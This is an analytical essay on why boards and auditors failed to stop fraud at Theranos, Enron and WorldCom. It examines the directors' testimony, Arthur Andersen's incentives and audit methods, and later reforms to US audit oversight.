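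Holmes's statements about money and military work were as far from the truth. In November 2013 Balwani told her that Theranos had $15 million in cash. The company was spending up to $2 million a week, and at that rate the cash would last less than two months. It had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years. The claims below come from investors' testimony and the SEC's allegations.

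| Subject | What investors heard | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the device | More than 1,000 billing codes for tests | 12 tests |
| Revenue from the Defense Department | $200 million | About $300,000, from three contracts |
| Total revenue in 2014 | $108 million | Little more than $100,000 |
| Use by the military | In Afghanistan and on medical evacuation helicopters | A study of burns, and no use in the field |
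| Walgreens stores by the end of 2015 | 800 or 900 | The expansion had stalled by late 2014 |

The $108 million figure is especially hard to excuse as a founder's optimism, because Holmes gave it to a potential investor in August 2015 as the result for a year that had already ended.

An audit would very likely have caught a revenue figure inflated a thousandfold, since an auditor can compare reported sales with contracts and bank deposits. But American law does not generally require private companies to publish audited accounts. According to the SEC, a typical Theranos investor's binder contained a letter from Holmes, a slide presentation, legal documents, the reports on work with drug companies, press articles and financial projections. The SEC's list includes no audited financial statements. That does not prove that none existed, but people invested hundreds of millions of dollars based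 on this material.

Balwani drafted the projections, the numbers that mattered most to Theranos's investors. The company's controller, So Han Spivey, who managed its finances from 2006 to 2017, testified that she had never given projections to investors and had not prepared the document forecasting $140 million in revenue for 2014, as CFO reported from the trial.

### Deceived investors and deceived directors

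The criminal charges against Holmes and Balwani concerned investors and patients, and none accused either of them of deceiving the board. The jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud, one each for the hedge fund Partner Fund Management, the investment firm RDV and the lawyer Daniel Mosley. It acquitted her on the patient counts it considered and could not agree on three counts involving earlier investors. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts.

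Holmes was sentenced to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. The trial judge also ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, mostly to twelve investors, with $54.5 million for Walgreens and the grocery chain Safeway. The Ninth Circuit upheld the sentences and restitution in February 2025 and again in its amended opinion that December. Balwani argued that prosecutors had failed to correct false testimony by two investors. In autumn 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported in January that Holmes had applied for a commutation. In September she was still in prison and due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house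 in August 2027* (2026).

The verdicts are strong evidence about what Holmes told investors and much weaker evidence about what her directors believed. The two groups were not in the same position. Partner Fund Management put $96.1 million into Theranos in February 2014 after two months of inquiries. Parloff (2016), in *Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos*, set out what the fund said it had heard from Holmes and Balwani: that Theranos's own technology could already handle 99.9% of the tests that doctors order. The fund knew that 1% or 2% of tests still needed a needle in the arm, but it thought that Theranos analyzed nearly all of those samples on its own machines as well. It said it began to learn otherwise from the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015. (Theranos replied that most of the statements in the lawsuit dated from after the fund had invested.)

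The directors had years of contact with the company and a legal right to inspect its records. Some also knew things that contradicted what investors were hearing. Roughead knew that Theranos sometimes used other companies' analyzers. In June 2014 Holmes told a director that she was thinking of ending the partnership with Safeway, but she was still presenting it to investors as ongoing that autumn. Mattis had followed Theranos's dealings with the military closely enough to testify about them in detail.

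To notice these contradictions, a director would have had to find out what Holmes was telling investors. The trials did not need to establish whether any director did so, but the directors' own accounts suggest that they did not try.

### What the directors said under oath

Lawyers questioned Shultz and Roughead in the spring of 2017 as part of Partner Fund Management's lawsuit against Theranos. Bloomberg reported on excerpts of their testimony that a Delaware court unsealed that May. Shultz, whose grandson Tyler had worked at Theranos and stopped believing in it, had trusted what Holmes told him about the technology. "I didn't probe into it," he testified. "It didn't occur to me."

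Roughead's testimony is more revealing because he knew part of the truth. He said he had known that Theranos made some use of commercial analyzers but learned how extensive it was only from the press. Even then, he did not turn to Holmes and "ask her directly" whether Theranos's own system was viable. Axios noted that as of March 20, 2017, Theranos had not commissioned an outside investigation of the allegations. By then, almost a year and a half had passed since the first articles, and federal inspectors had found dangerous failings in the laboratory.

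Theranos called the excerpts a misleading version of the record, and they do show only part of it. Directors also have some reason to prefer looking incurious to looking complicit. But a witness who wanted to protect his reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that he had asked nothing even after newspapers had raised the question.

Mattis testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that the military had never put the Edison into the field, installed it on a medical evacuation aircraft or used it to treat troops on the battlefield. In 2013 he had pressed for a pilot project on large Navy ships that would compare Theranos's devices with approved ones to see whether they were faster or more accurate, Good Morning America reported. The comparison never took place. It was a good idea because the result would not have depended on Holmes's word, and it did not require a vote. Mattis also told the court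 that he eventually no longer knew what to believe about Theranos.

He had invested $85,000 of his own money in the company, which suggests he believed in it at the time. This is weaker evidence than the WorldCom directors' share purchases, because company documents put his pay as a director at about $150,000.

### What directors without votes could have done

The structural explanation is strongest for the period after October 2015. By then nobody needed inside information to doubt Theranos, yet Holmes remained chief executive for more than two and a half years. Her control ended with a March 2018 settlement with the SEC, in which she agreed to convert her supervoting shares into ordinary ones. She resigned that June, just before prosecutors announced charges, according to Fortune (2021). Neither concealment nor a missing audit can explain why she lasted so long after the exposure.

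But if the directors' main problem had been a lack of power, there should be signs that they pushed Holmes and lost. Shultz and Roughead described not pushing her at all. Directors can question a founder even when her supervoting shares prevent them from removing her, so those shares do not explain why they fail to ask.

An earlier, less famous Theranos board did challenge Holmes. John Carreyrou, who broke the Theranos story in the *Wall Street Journal*, recounts the episode in *Bad Blood* (2018). In 2008 two executives warned a director that Holmes's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The board decided to replace her as chief executive and called her in to tell her. Over about two hours she admitted mistakes, promised to change and persuaded the directors to keep her. Both executives soon lost their jobs.

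This happened about six years before the supervoting shares existed. Holmes may already have owned enough stock to outlast the directors if they had gone ahead, but on Carreyrou's account she persuaded them not to, which more voting power for the board would not have prevented.

Carreyrou better supports the claim that founders shape their boards. Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, joined the board in 2006 and kept asking why the product was late. The chairman told him that Holmes wanted him to leave, and Tevanian resigned in 2007. If skeptics leave and admirers stay, fewer directors remain who would use whatever power the board has.

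Board members who asked Holmes herself about the newspaper reports would probably have learned little, since she had ready answers for others who raised concerns. When Safeway's general counsel asked about rumors of technical problems, she and Balwani assured him there were none. Kingshuk Das, a laboratory director she hired in 2016, told her that the Edison appeared not to have worked "from the very beginning", and she blamed the way the laboratory was run.

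However, Holmes did not control every source of evidence as tightly as the structural account assumes. Spivey knew how little revenue Theranos had, and a weekly report showed the cash shortage, according to CBS News' *Theranos Trial*. The laboratory's directors knew which machines were in use. The Food and Drug Administration had been writing to Theranos since late 2013 to say that its tests needed approval, while Holmes was telling investors she was seeking it voluntarily. A director could have asked to see any of these records, and the right to inspect them does not depend on voting power. Holmes could have removed a director who insisted, but that would have given the other directors reason to suspect a problem.

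Directors may even have had access to one accurate set of figures. The SEC alleged that Theranos gave its true revenue to an outside firm it had hired to value its common stock. Companies usually commission such valuations so that the board can set a price for employees' stock options. If Theranos's board used this one in the usual way, any director could have read a report based on the real numbers.

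Resignation was the directors' strongest check on Holmes, because she needed their reputations to attract investors. In early 2014 she had a few months of cash, an unfinished product and a board that impressed investors. If a former secretary of state had resigned then and explained why, the fundraising could have collapsed, and Holmes's votes could not have prevented it. A quiet departure would have had much less effect. According to the company, eight directors left the board in July 2015, but the public did not learn of it for three months because a private company does not have to announce such changes.

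Speaking publicly carries more risk, because directors generally have to keep the company's affairs confidential, and a false accusation could ruin an honest business and lead to a lawsuit. A director could still have written privately to a regulator without any voting power, as Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory worker, eventually did.

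## Arthur Andersen and the view that the auditors were the failed safeguard

Enron and WorldCom, unlike Theranos, were legally required to publish audited accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies, approved both companies' accounts year after year. When the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations confronted Enron's directors with evidence of risky accounting, every director it had interviewed pointed out that Andersen had given the company a clean opinion each year.

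The directors have a point, since the law lets them rely on experts. If an auditor approves false accounts, a board that trusts the auditor's opinion may have done nothing worse than rely on the wrong firm. This doesn't explain why Arthur Andersen, which had so much to lose, approved these figures.

### What an auditor stands to gain and lose

Investors cannot check a company's books, and the managers who keep them have reasons to make the company look better than it is. Investors therefore rely on an auditor, an outside professional who acts as a gatekeeper by approving the accounts or withholding approval. They trust that approval because the auditor has built a reputation over decades and many clients, and risks that reputation each time it approves a set of accounts.

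The best-known account of how this can fail is *Understanding Enron* (2002), by John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia. Coffee thought commentators saw in Enron whatever they already believed. He considered its board too unusual to prove anything about boards in general, but thought its gatekeepers had failed for reasons that applied elsewhere. He argued that during the 1990s, the expected cost to gatekeepers of going along with a client's misbehavior fell while the expected benefit rose.

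Changes in the law reduced auditors' liability for their clients' fraud. In 1994 the Supreme Court barred private investors from suing people who had only aided a securities fraud. In 1995 Congress made fraud suits harder to bring and let defendants who had not knowingly broken the law pay, in most cases, only their own share of the damages. Auditors also had more to gain from pleasing clients, because their firms now sold other services that were more profitable than audits. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee described the audit as "a kind of portal of entry" through which firms met a client's finance executives and sold them consulting.

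The argument fits in one line. An auditor has a financial reason to let bad accounting pass when

*B* > *p* × (*R* + *L*)

Here *B* is the profit the auditor would lose by refusing, usually because the client would leave, and *p* is the chance that the accounting comes to light and people blame the auditor. *R* is the future business the auditor would lose along with its reputation, and *L* is the cost of damages and fines. Dividing both sides by (*R* + *L*) gives the break-even chance of exposure, *B* / (*R* + *L*). Going along with the client is profitable whenever *p* is lower than this.

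Suppose a firm makes $10 million a year on a client and expects to keep it for ten years, so that refusing costs $100 million. Exposure would cost the firm $5 billion in lost business and $1 billion in damages. The partner who runs the audit earns $1 million a year, would earn $400,000 without this client, and has ten years left before retirement. Refusing costs him $6 million. Exposure ends his career and costs him the full $10 million. (All these numbers are invented, and they ignore interest.)

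| | The firm | The partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | $100 million | $6 million |
| Cost of exposure | $6 billion | $10 million |
| Break-even chance of exposure | 1.7% | 60% |
| Expected cost if the chance is 5% | $300 million | $0.5 million |

At a 5% chance of exposure, the firm does better by refusing and the partner does better by going along. The example leaves out the risk of prison and a bad conscience, but these would have to weigh very heavily on the partner to make refusing the better choice. A firm can act only through its partners, so its reputation protects investors only if someone other than the partner with the most to lose by refusing can make the decision.

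Enron, for all its size, was a small part of Andersen's business. Coffee's rule of thumb was that an auditor would once have been irrational to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than 1% of its revenue. Enron fell below that line, paying Andersen about $52 million in 2000, when the firm's worldwide revenue was around $9 billion. The temptation was much greater in local offices, where a large client's fees can matter a great deal. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, measured clients against the local office that signs the audit report. WorldCom ranked among Andersen's top 20 engagements by fees, but it was the largest client of the Jackson, Mississippi, office.

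### Enron's auditor knew and agreed

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did extensive internal auditing for Enron, in what the company called "an integrated audit".

Andersen helped design deals that it later had to audit. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran partnerships called LJM that traded with Enron and made its accounts look better. A committee of Enron's board found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for advice on LJM and another entity called Chewco. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, a set of entities that relied heavily on Enron's own stock. Most directors liked having the auditor involved in deals from the start. One director, John Wakeham, had worried that Andersen might be too close to management.

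Andersen understood the risks well. Its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category. Lead partner David Duncan and four others signed the 2000 review, which rated the pressure on Enron's managers as very significant. The reviews noted that Enron used complex transactions to reach its earnings targets, and one comment read "Form over substance transactions".

On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. Michael Jones, one of the partners, wrote in an e-mail the next day that they had discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, and how much debt Enron kept off its balance sheet. Someone described part of Enron's reported earnings as "intelligent gambling". Jones also wrote that the fees might one day reach $100 million a year. The partners kept the client, reasoning that Andersen had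 the right people and processes to manage the risk.

Andersen had a Professional Standards Group, a panel of in-house accounting experts who advised audit partners on hard cases. Carl Bass, one of its members, objected to the accounting for some of Enron's deals with Fastow's partnerships. But the team that served a client could overrule the group, and Andersen's Enron team did so more than once. In March 2001, a few weeks after the partners' meeting, Andersen removed Bass from his role on the Enron account at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators that they had known nothing about this.

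Here the inequality describes what happened fairly closely. The people who made the decision depended on the client, and the specialists, who would share the blame but not the fees, could only advise. Duncan and his colleagues may instead have honestly thought the accounting was aggressive but permissible, in which case they were not knowingly trading the firm's name for fees. The 2001 meeting gives this some support, because partners who believed they were approving a fraud were unlikely to put their worries in an e-mail. But people more easily convince themselves of something when a great deal of money depends on it, and the specialists who looked at the same deals with less at stake disagreed. In the autumn of 2001 Andersen decided that a method it had recommended for the Raptors broke accounting rules, and Enron had to cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

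Andersen was more open with Enron's board than with WorldCom's. It warned the audit committee in February 1999, and in later briefings, that some of the accounting was high-risk, but the directors could not recall it ever objecting to a particular transaction. At the Senate hearing, Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, the former audit committee chairman, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. Jaedicke said no, adding, "They would not last very long if they did that." He seems to have meant this as a defense of having asked, but it better supports finding out some other way. He had rarely spoken to Andersen outside official meetings.

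### WorldCom's auditor was shut out

WorldCom's executives kept their worst accounting from Andersen. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew about the capitalised line costs. After KPMG took over the audit in 2002, Scott Sullivan and David Myers both told KPMG's lead partner that they had never informed Andersen about those entries.

Andersen still had strong commercial reasons to be agreeable. From 1999 to 2001 WorldCom paid it $7.8 million to audit the parent company's accounts, $6.6 million for audits that other countries required, and about $50 million for consulting, tax work and help with lawsuits. Andersen told the audit committee that the audits cost more than it charged for them, and described the difference as an investment in WorldCom. Selling the audits at a loss gave Andersen a reason to keep their cost down. The 2001 audit took about 15,000 hours and brought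 in $2 million.

An auditor can check a balance by tracing it back to the underlying invoices and contracts. Andersen mostly used a quicker method called a controls-based audit. The firm listed what could go wrong in WorldCom's accounts, looked at the procedures meant to prevent it, tested whether staff followed them, and did little further checking where the procedures seemed sound. Many firms worked this way, and it makes sense for catching ordinary mistakes. If every invoice needs two signatures, an auditor can check a few dozen to see whether staff obey the rule.

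The method is much weaker against fraud by the people who run the procedures. In October 1999, the SEC's chief accountant told a panel on auditing that the executives responsible for a company's controls were the same group that committed fraud.

The weakness affected how Andersen tested capital spending at WorldCom. The firm chose a handful of construction projects and checked an invoice or similar document for each. But the capitalised line costs belonged to no project and had no spending authorisation, so no sample of projects could have revealed them. Andersen might have found them by adding up the authorised projects and comparing the sum with the reported total. In June 2001, the month before the $560 million entry, Andersen's team held a session on how WorldCom could commit fraud. The team identified improper capitalisation and unsupported head-office entries as significant risks,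 but judged them unlikely and did not change its tests.

The false entries were conspicuous. One took exactly $334 million off the accruals for international line costs in the second quarter of 2000, and another, a year later, was for $560 million. Neither had identifiable support. Real bills seldom add up to a whole number of millions, so such figures suggest that somebody started with the total. Andersen asked every quarter for a list of significant head-office entries, but its files contain no such list. It apparently never tested the international accruals managed in the United States. Myers and Buford Yates had staff cut those accruals by more than $1.2 billion, about a fifth of the total.

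Most of these entries were visible in the computerised ledger. One employee who searched it in May 2002 found the capitalised costs in about ten minutes. Andersen was never able to search it. In 1998 WorldCom's treasurer ordered staff never to give Andersen access to the financial reporting system, and Myers wrote the following year that "we fought" Andersen over this. Yet Ebbers, Sullivan and Myers assured Andersen in quarterly letters that they had made all financial records available. Andersen had asked for the ledger and not received it, so it could have known that the letters were untrue.

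Some of what WorldCom gave Andersen was false. In the third quarter of 2001, the Corporate Unallocated accounts, where staff put most of the questionable revenue, showed $299 million, 42% more than the quarter before. Staff prepared a separate version of the revenue report for Andersen. In this version, they moved $211 million of this revenue into the sales regions, where the items no longer appeared by name, and spread it over July, August and September to avoid a jump in the last month. Where a region's revenue was falling, they added a few million dollars to level it out. Some of them called this version the "Special MonRev", after the monthly revenue report it imitated. Staff did the same thing the next quarter.

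An auditor can reasonably say that documents like these deceived it, but that defense is weaker when the auditor also has evidence that something is wrong. Andersen had a good deal of such evidence. Its own schedules showed $2.7 billion of completed construction projects for the first nine months of 2001, while a schedule from WorldCom showed $5.6 billion. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that anyone at Andersen looked into the difference.

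Andersen received its clearest warning in October 2000, when WorldCom employees in Britain told its auditors there that American head office had made them take $33.6 million out of their line cost accruals, and that they had no documents to support it. The British auditors told their American colleagues. Andersen's manager on the audit spoke to WorldCom's executives and seems to have accepted their explanation. The manager's handwritten note includes the phrase "Forgot to tell us". There is no evidence that Andersen asked for the supporting documents, which did not exist. Myers reprimanded the employee who had spoken up and told him never to do it again.

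Beresford and colleagues considered WorldCom's treatment of its auditors a red flag in itself. Auditing standards list denied access to records among the possible signs of fraud, and Andersen's internal reviews rated WorldCom no better than "fair" on access. One partner wrote of the maximum-risk rating, "If this job is not maximum, none are." Andersen apparently told WorldCom's directors none of this. Though they would have struggled to follow an argument about accruals, they could have understood that the company would not let its auditor see the ledger.

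Beresford and colleagues saw only some of Andersen's documents and could not question its staff, so they may have missed some explanations. Melvin Dick, the partner in charge of the audit, did testify before Congress, at the hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Wrong Numbers* (2002). He said that WorldCom had never given Andersen the head-office entries and that Andersen's auditing software had found nothing that called for more work. The software looked for unusual changes between periods, which the false entries had smoothed out, and in several cases Andersen's staff had also entered figures for the wrong entity.

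### Approving bad accounting and failing to find it

Coffee's inequality describes an auditor who knows that the accounting is bad and decides whether to object. That fits Enron, but at WorldCom, Andersen mostly did not know. It did learn that WorldCom had released $290 million of tax accruals, which allowed the company to report the tax rate it wanted, and it approved an annual report that did not disclose the release.

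For an auditor who does not know, the choice is about how hard to look. Suppose an extra test costs *c*, the chance that the client is committing fraud is *f*, and the test would catch a fraud with probability *d*. If a missed fraud eventually comes out, the firm has no financial reason to run the test when

*c* > *f* × *d* × (*R* + *L*)

With the invented figures used above, a firm that puts the chance of fraud at one in a thousand, and the test's chance of finding it at one in two, should spend up to $3 million on the test, which is more than the price of the whole $2 million audit. But that limit depends almost entirely on *f*, the estimated chance of fraud, and in its annual assessments Andersen described the possibility of harm from management fraud at WorldCom as minimal.

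Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, gives a reason to expect superficial audits. Auditors serve investors, but managers hire them and may prefer an undemanding audit. If they do, an audit firm gains little by doing better work than its rivals, so it competes by cutting costs.

But neither cost nor a low estimate of the risk of fraud explains why Andersen did not examine WorldCom's ledger. Looking at it would have cost almost nothing. The only risk was in insisting, which meant a quarrel with Sullivan and Myers that might have lost Andersen the client. In this respect, Andersen's position at WorldCom was closer to its position at Enron than the difference in what it knew at the two companies would suggest.

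The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Separating auditing from consulting would have made it easier for Andersen to say no to Enron, but would not have given Andersen access to WorldCom's ledger. Access to the ledger would have helped little at Enron, because Andersen had helped to draw up the deals.

### Andersen's prosecution and collapse

The simplest objection to Coffee's theory is that Andersen no longer exists. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron, Duncan told his team to follow the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. Staff shredded papers and deleted files in large quantities until November 9, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen's records. Clients began to leave. On January 28, 2002, as Mises Daily recounts, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Justice Department would seek an obstruction charge over the shredding. Companies that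 Andersen audited then traded at about 6% less than comparable companies with other auditors, and clients left in large numbers. The indictment followed on March 14.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The statute applied to people who "corruptly" persuaded others to withhold or destroy documents. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The justices held that the instructions were flawed because they required too little consciousness of wrongdoing and no link between the shredding and a particular official proceeding. Prosecutors did not retry the case because little of the firm remained.

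Andersen's trial was about document shredding, and no court in that case decided whether the firm should have approved Enron's accounts. Even so, critics used to cite the conviction as proof that the audits were bad, and Andersen's defenders sometimes cite its reversal as proof that they were sound.

In 1990 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, wrote that it would be "irrational" for accountants to join in a client's fraud, because their greatest asset is a reputation for honesty. Coffee answers that such irrationality has become rather common. Andersen's collapse does show that the firm had an enormous amount to lose, as Easterbrook's argument requires. But the argument also depends on how likely that loss looked to the partners at the time, and their recent experience was reassuring. In June 2001 Andersen had paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management,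 and it went on auditing some of the largest companies in the country. The scale of the collapse also makes it more plausible that the partners were protecting their own interests rather than the firm's.

It is hard to say how much of the damage was reputational. The 6% discount appeared after news of a possible prosecution, and a convicted firm could not expect to keep auditing listed companies. Clients who left may have worried about Andersen's honesty, or just about having no auditor by the summer.

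Better evidence against Coffee comes from ordinary clients. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* describes a study in which David Larcker and a colleague examined clients of seven accounting firms, including Andersen, for large gaps between earnings and cash flow, a common sign of strained accounting. The accounting firms were more careful with the accounts of clients they depended on for more of their revenue. The researchers concluded that the auditors were careful because they were concerned about their reputations.

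That is a problem for the view that large fees generally corrupt auditors. It is less of a problem for the claim that they sometimes do, since a pattern across many clients can coexist with a few severe audit failures. The measure also misses WorldCom's treatment of line costs as assets. This raised reported earnings and reported cash from operations by the same amount, because companies list spending on assets separately from operating cash flow, so the gap between earnings and operating cash did not change.

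### Whether auditors are there to catch fraud

Accountants have long complained that the public expects them to investigate fraud. An audit offers only reasonable assurance. Investors who want a fraud investigation every year should expect to pay for it, since checking every entry at a company of WorldCom's size would cost far more than $2 million.

This is generally a fair defense of an auditor who asked the right questions and received convincing lies. It is a weaker defense of Andersen, which asked for the ledger and the list of head-office entries and then proceeded without them. Courts do not always accept the argument either. In 2018 a federal judge ordered PricewaterhouseCoopers to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank, although the firm later settled for less.

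The objection does expose a weakness in how boards used auditors. WorldCom's audit committee took comfort from an audit whose limits its members apparently did not understand. Directors who plan to rely on an auditor's opinion should at least know how much checking the auditor did.

### How the United States oversees auditors in 2026

Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted or banned many of the other services that Andersen had sold to WorldCom, and it requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to rotate off after five years. Later SEC rules discourage firms from paying audit partners for selling other services to the companies they audit. Rotation reduces the amount a partner loses by refusing. In the example above, a partner who must give up the client in two years loses $1.2 million by refusing instead of $6 million, and his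 break-even chance of exposure drops from 60% to 12%.

The act also ended the profession's regulation of itself. The PCAOB, which the SEC supervises, now writes the standards for audits of public companies, inspects the firms and can punish them. Inspections have found plenty to criticize. Coffee cites an international group of audit regulators that reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits its members inspected in 2017, and he wondered how a hospital would react to a similar figure for surgery. (A deficiency means that the auditor did too little work, which is not the same as the accounts being wrong.)

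In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. In June 2026 the PCAOB set up a process for firms to consult it and get quicker, more consistent guidance (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB makes firm consultation process*). In the autumn it revised its plans for new standards and rules after asking for public comment on them for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

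Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, reported in November that the PCAOB had created five specialist units in its enforcement division. A new standard, QC 1000, on how firms control the quality of their own work, takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*. Andersen's internal quality control failed when the firm let its Enron team overrule its own experts.

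Audit committees now formally hire the auditor, but management still deals with the auditor from day to day, and Coffee still described auditors in 2019 as hired by management. He thought that further bans on consulting would achieve little. He proposed that regulators publish grades for auditors, on a fixed curve so that they could not all do well, and that holders of perhaps 10% of a company's shares be able to nominate a replacement auditor for a shareholder vote. Both ideas would give investors more influence over auditors. The PCAOB has been cutting back its own link to investors. In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

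## What the directors could have known at the time

Most of the Enron directors whom Senate staff interviewed said they had no hint of trouble until mid-October 2001, less than two months before the bankruptcy. Carl Levin, the senator who chaired the inquiry, responded with a chart of well over a dozen warnings that the board had received since February 1999. In *Levin's Opening Statement* (2002), he said directors should ask tough questions and reject deals that look wrong, though they are "not expected to be detectives".

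The warnings differed in how much work directors would have had to do to find them. Some reached the boards without anyone asking. Others would have come out if a director had asked the right person one good question, and the rest were in records that directors could have inspected but never saw. Most of the evidence should be in those records if executives hid the facts from their boards, or in the directors' own papers if directors ignored what they knew.

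### From the board's papers to the company's records

Enron's directors received a lot of information, beginning with Andersen's 1999 briefing on high-risk accounting. At a special meeting that June, the board waived the conflict-of-interest rules in the company's code of conduct so that Andrew Fastow could run the LJM partnerships while still chief financial officer. According to Levin, no board member had ever done such a thing or heard of it. The directors approved waivers for Fastow three times over the next 16 months.

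In September 1999 Enron's directors approved moving Whitewing, a $1.5 billion joint venture, off the company's balance sheet. In May 2000 they approved the first of the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments but relied on Enron's own shares to cover them. Senator Carl Levin called this Enron "hedging with itself". If the investments and the shares fell together, the protection would fail just when Enron needed it. By October 2000 the board knew that $27 billion of assets, almost half the total, was off the balance sheet. By April 2001 it knew that 64% of Enron's assets were troubled or not performing.

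The directors could have learned other facts by asking. For 2000, Enron paid about $430 million in ordinary annual bonuses and another $320 million to about 65 executives under a program tied to the share price, a total of $750 million in a year when the company's net income was $975 million. The compensation committee had approved the plans, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that apparently no one on the compensation committee had ever added up the numbers.

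The committee also knew that Kenneth Lay, the chairman, had a $4 million credit line from the company, which the committee raised to $7.5 million in August 2001. It did not know that he was using the line to sell shares. Lay would borrow the full amount, repay it in Enron stock and borrow again, at times on several days in a row. He took out more than $77 million in a year this way, and because the sales counted as loan repayments, he could delay disclosing them to the public. The committee would have discovered this if it had asked how much Lay had borrowed that year. Charles LeMaistre, who had chaired the committee, told the senators that it had never been responsible for monitoring the credit line, although only the board had the authority to restrain Lay.

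Enron's side deals were better hidden. Enron reported selling seven assets to LJM at the end of the last two quarters of 1999 and later bought five of them back, some within six months. Levin said that such sales came with an understanding that Enron would buy the asset back, or with a hidden guarantee of the buyer's return, and neither appeared in the accounts. Even without knowing about these promises, directors could have asked what happened to the assets after they were sold.

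At WorldCom, nearly all the evidence was in the records. The slide that put capital spending for the second quarter of 2001 at $2,033 million was 38% too high, but nothing about the figure looked unusual. A director could have asked what the company had bought with the money, but Scott Sullivan would have had an answer ready. The managers who ran the network would have given a figure $560 million lower, because their version of the spending report left out the disguised costs. But WorldCom's directors hardly knew anyone other than Sullivan to ask.

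When internal auditors brought the capitalised costs to the audit committee in 2002, Beresford and colleagues found that its members took the matter seriously and acted promptly. The board dismissed Sullivan as soon as the company and its new auditors concluded that the accounting was improper. This supports the view that WorldCom's board lacked information more than the will to act, although by then Bernard Ebbers had left and the Enron scandal had made boards nervous.

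Much less is known about what Theranos's directors read. From late 2015 they had newspaper reports and the results of a federal inspection, which found that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Before that, the most useful evidence was outside the company. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had given oblique, deflective or evasive answers to technical questions, and the Ninth Circuit notes that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Years later, Theranos was still giving investors reports with Pfizer's logo. Any director who saw one could have called Pfizer to ask about it.

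Vein draws were another clue. Theranos promised to test blood from a finger, but customers could see when staff took it from a vein instead. A single vein draw proved little, since even Theranos's investors knew that a few tests needed one, but the share of customers who needed one was more informative. Walgreens knew that this share was high, which was one reason it reduced the number of stores offering the tests. Directors could have asked Walgreens for the figure. Trying the service themselves would have been less reliable, because Theranos allegedly adjusted the orders of potential investors who did so.

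Theranos's directors could have learned that the Edison kept failing quality checks only from the laboratory's own records or staff. The company's finances were easier to check, since a director could have asked for the tax return. In 2015 Theranos reported total income of less than $2 million to the tax authorities, while documents that one investor received projected a profit of $230 million by the end of that year.

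| | Reached the board | One good question away | Only in records or known to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Waivers for Fastow, $27 billion of assets off the balance sheet | Total bonuses, Lay's borrowing | Hidden guarantees to buyers |
| WorldCom | Ebbers's loans, line costs steady at 42% of revenue | Capital spending as network managers counted it | Unsupported ledger entries |
| Theranos | Press reports and inspection results, from late 2015 | Pfizer's opinion, the share of vein draws | Failed quality checks |

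The middle column is the most open to dispute, because it is easy to think of the right question once you know the answer.

### What outsiders saw in Enron's filings

Some people without access to Enron's boardroom doubted the company. James Chanos ran Kynikos Associates, a New York firm that specialized in short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. In February 2002 he told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that his interest in Enron began in October 2000 with a newspaper article about how energy traders kept their accounts.

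Enron used what Chanos called gain-on-sale accounting, in which a company estimates the future profit from a long contract and records it when it signs. Suppose a contract should earn $1 million a year for ten years. At an 8% interest rate, those profits are worth about $6.7 million today, and the company reports the whole amount before any of the cash arrives. If the estimate proves too high, the company has to report a loss later, and the easiest way to offset it is to sign a bigger contract with an equally optimistic estimate.

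Chanos then read Enron's annual filing for 1999. Even with this method, Enron earned only about 7% before tax on the capital it used, and he thought the capital probably cost closer to 9%. By his estimate, every $100 of capital brought in about $7 and cost about $9, so Enron was losing money in economic terms while it reported profits.

He also noticed that senior executives were selling a lot of stock. Enron told analysts that its new business of trading network capacity could be worth $20 to $30 a share, at a time when shares of other companies in that industry had collapsed. He repeatedly read the notes about Enron's deals with entities run by one of its own executives, but could not make sense of them. He began betting against the stock in November 2000.

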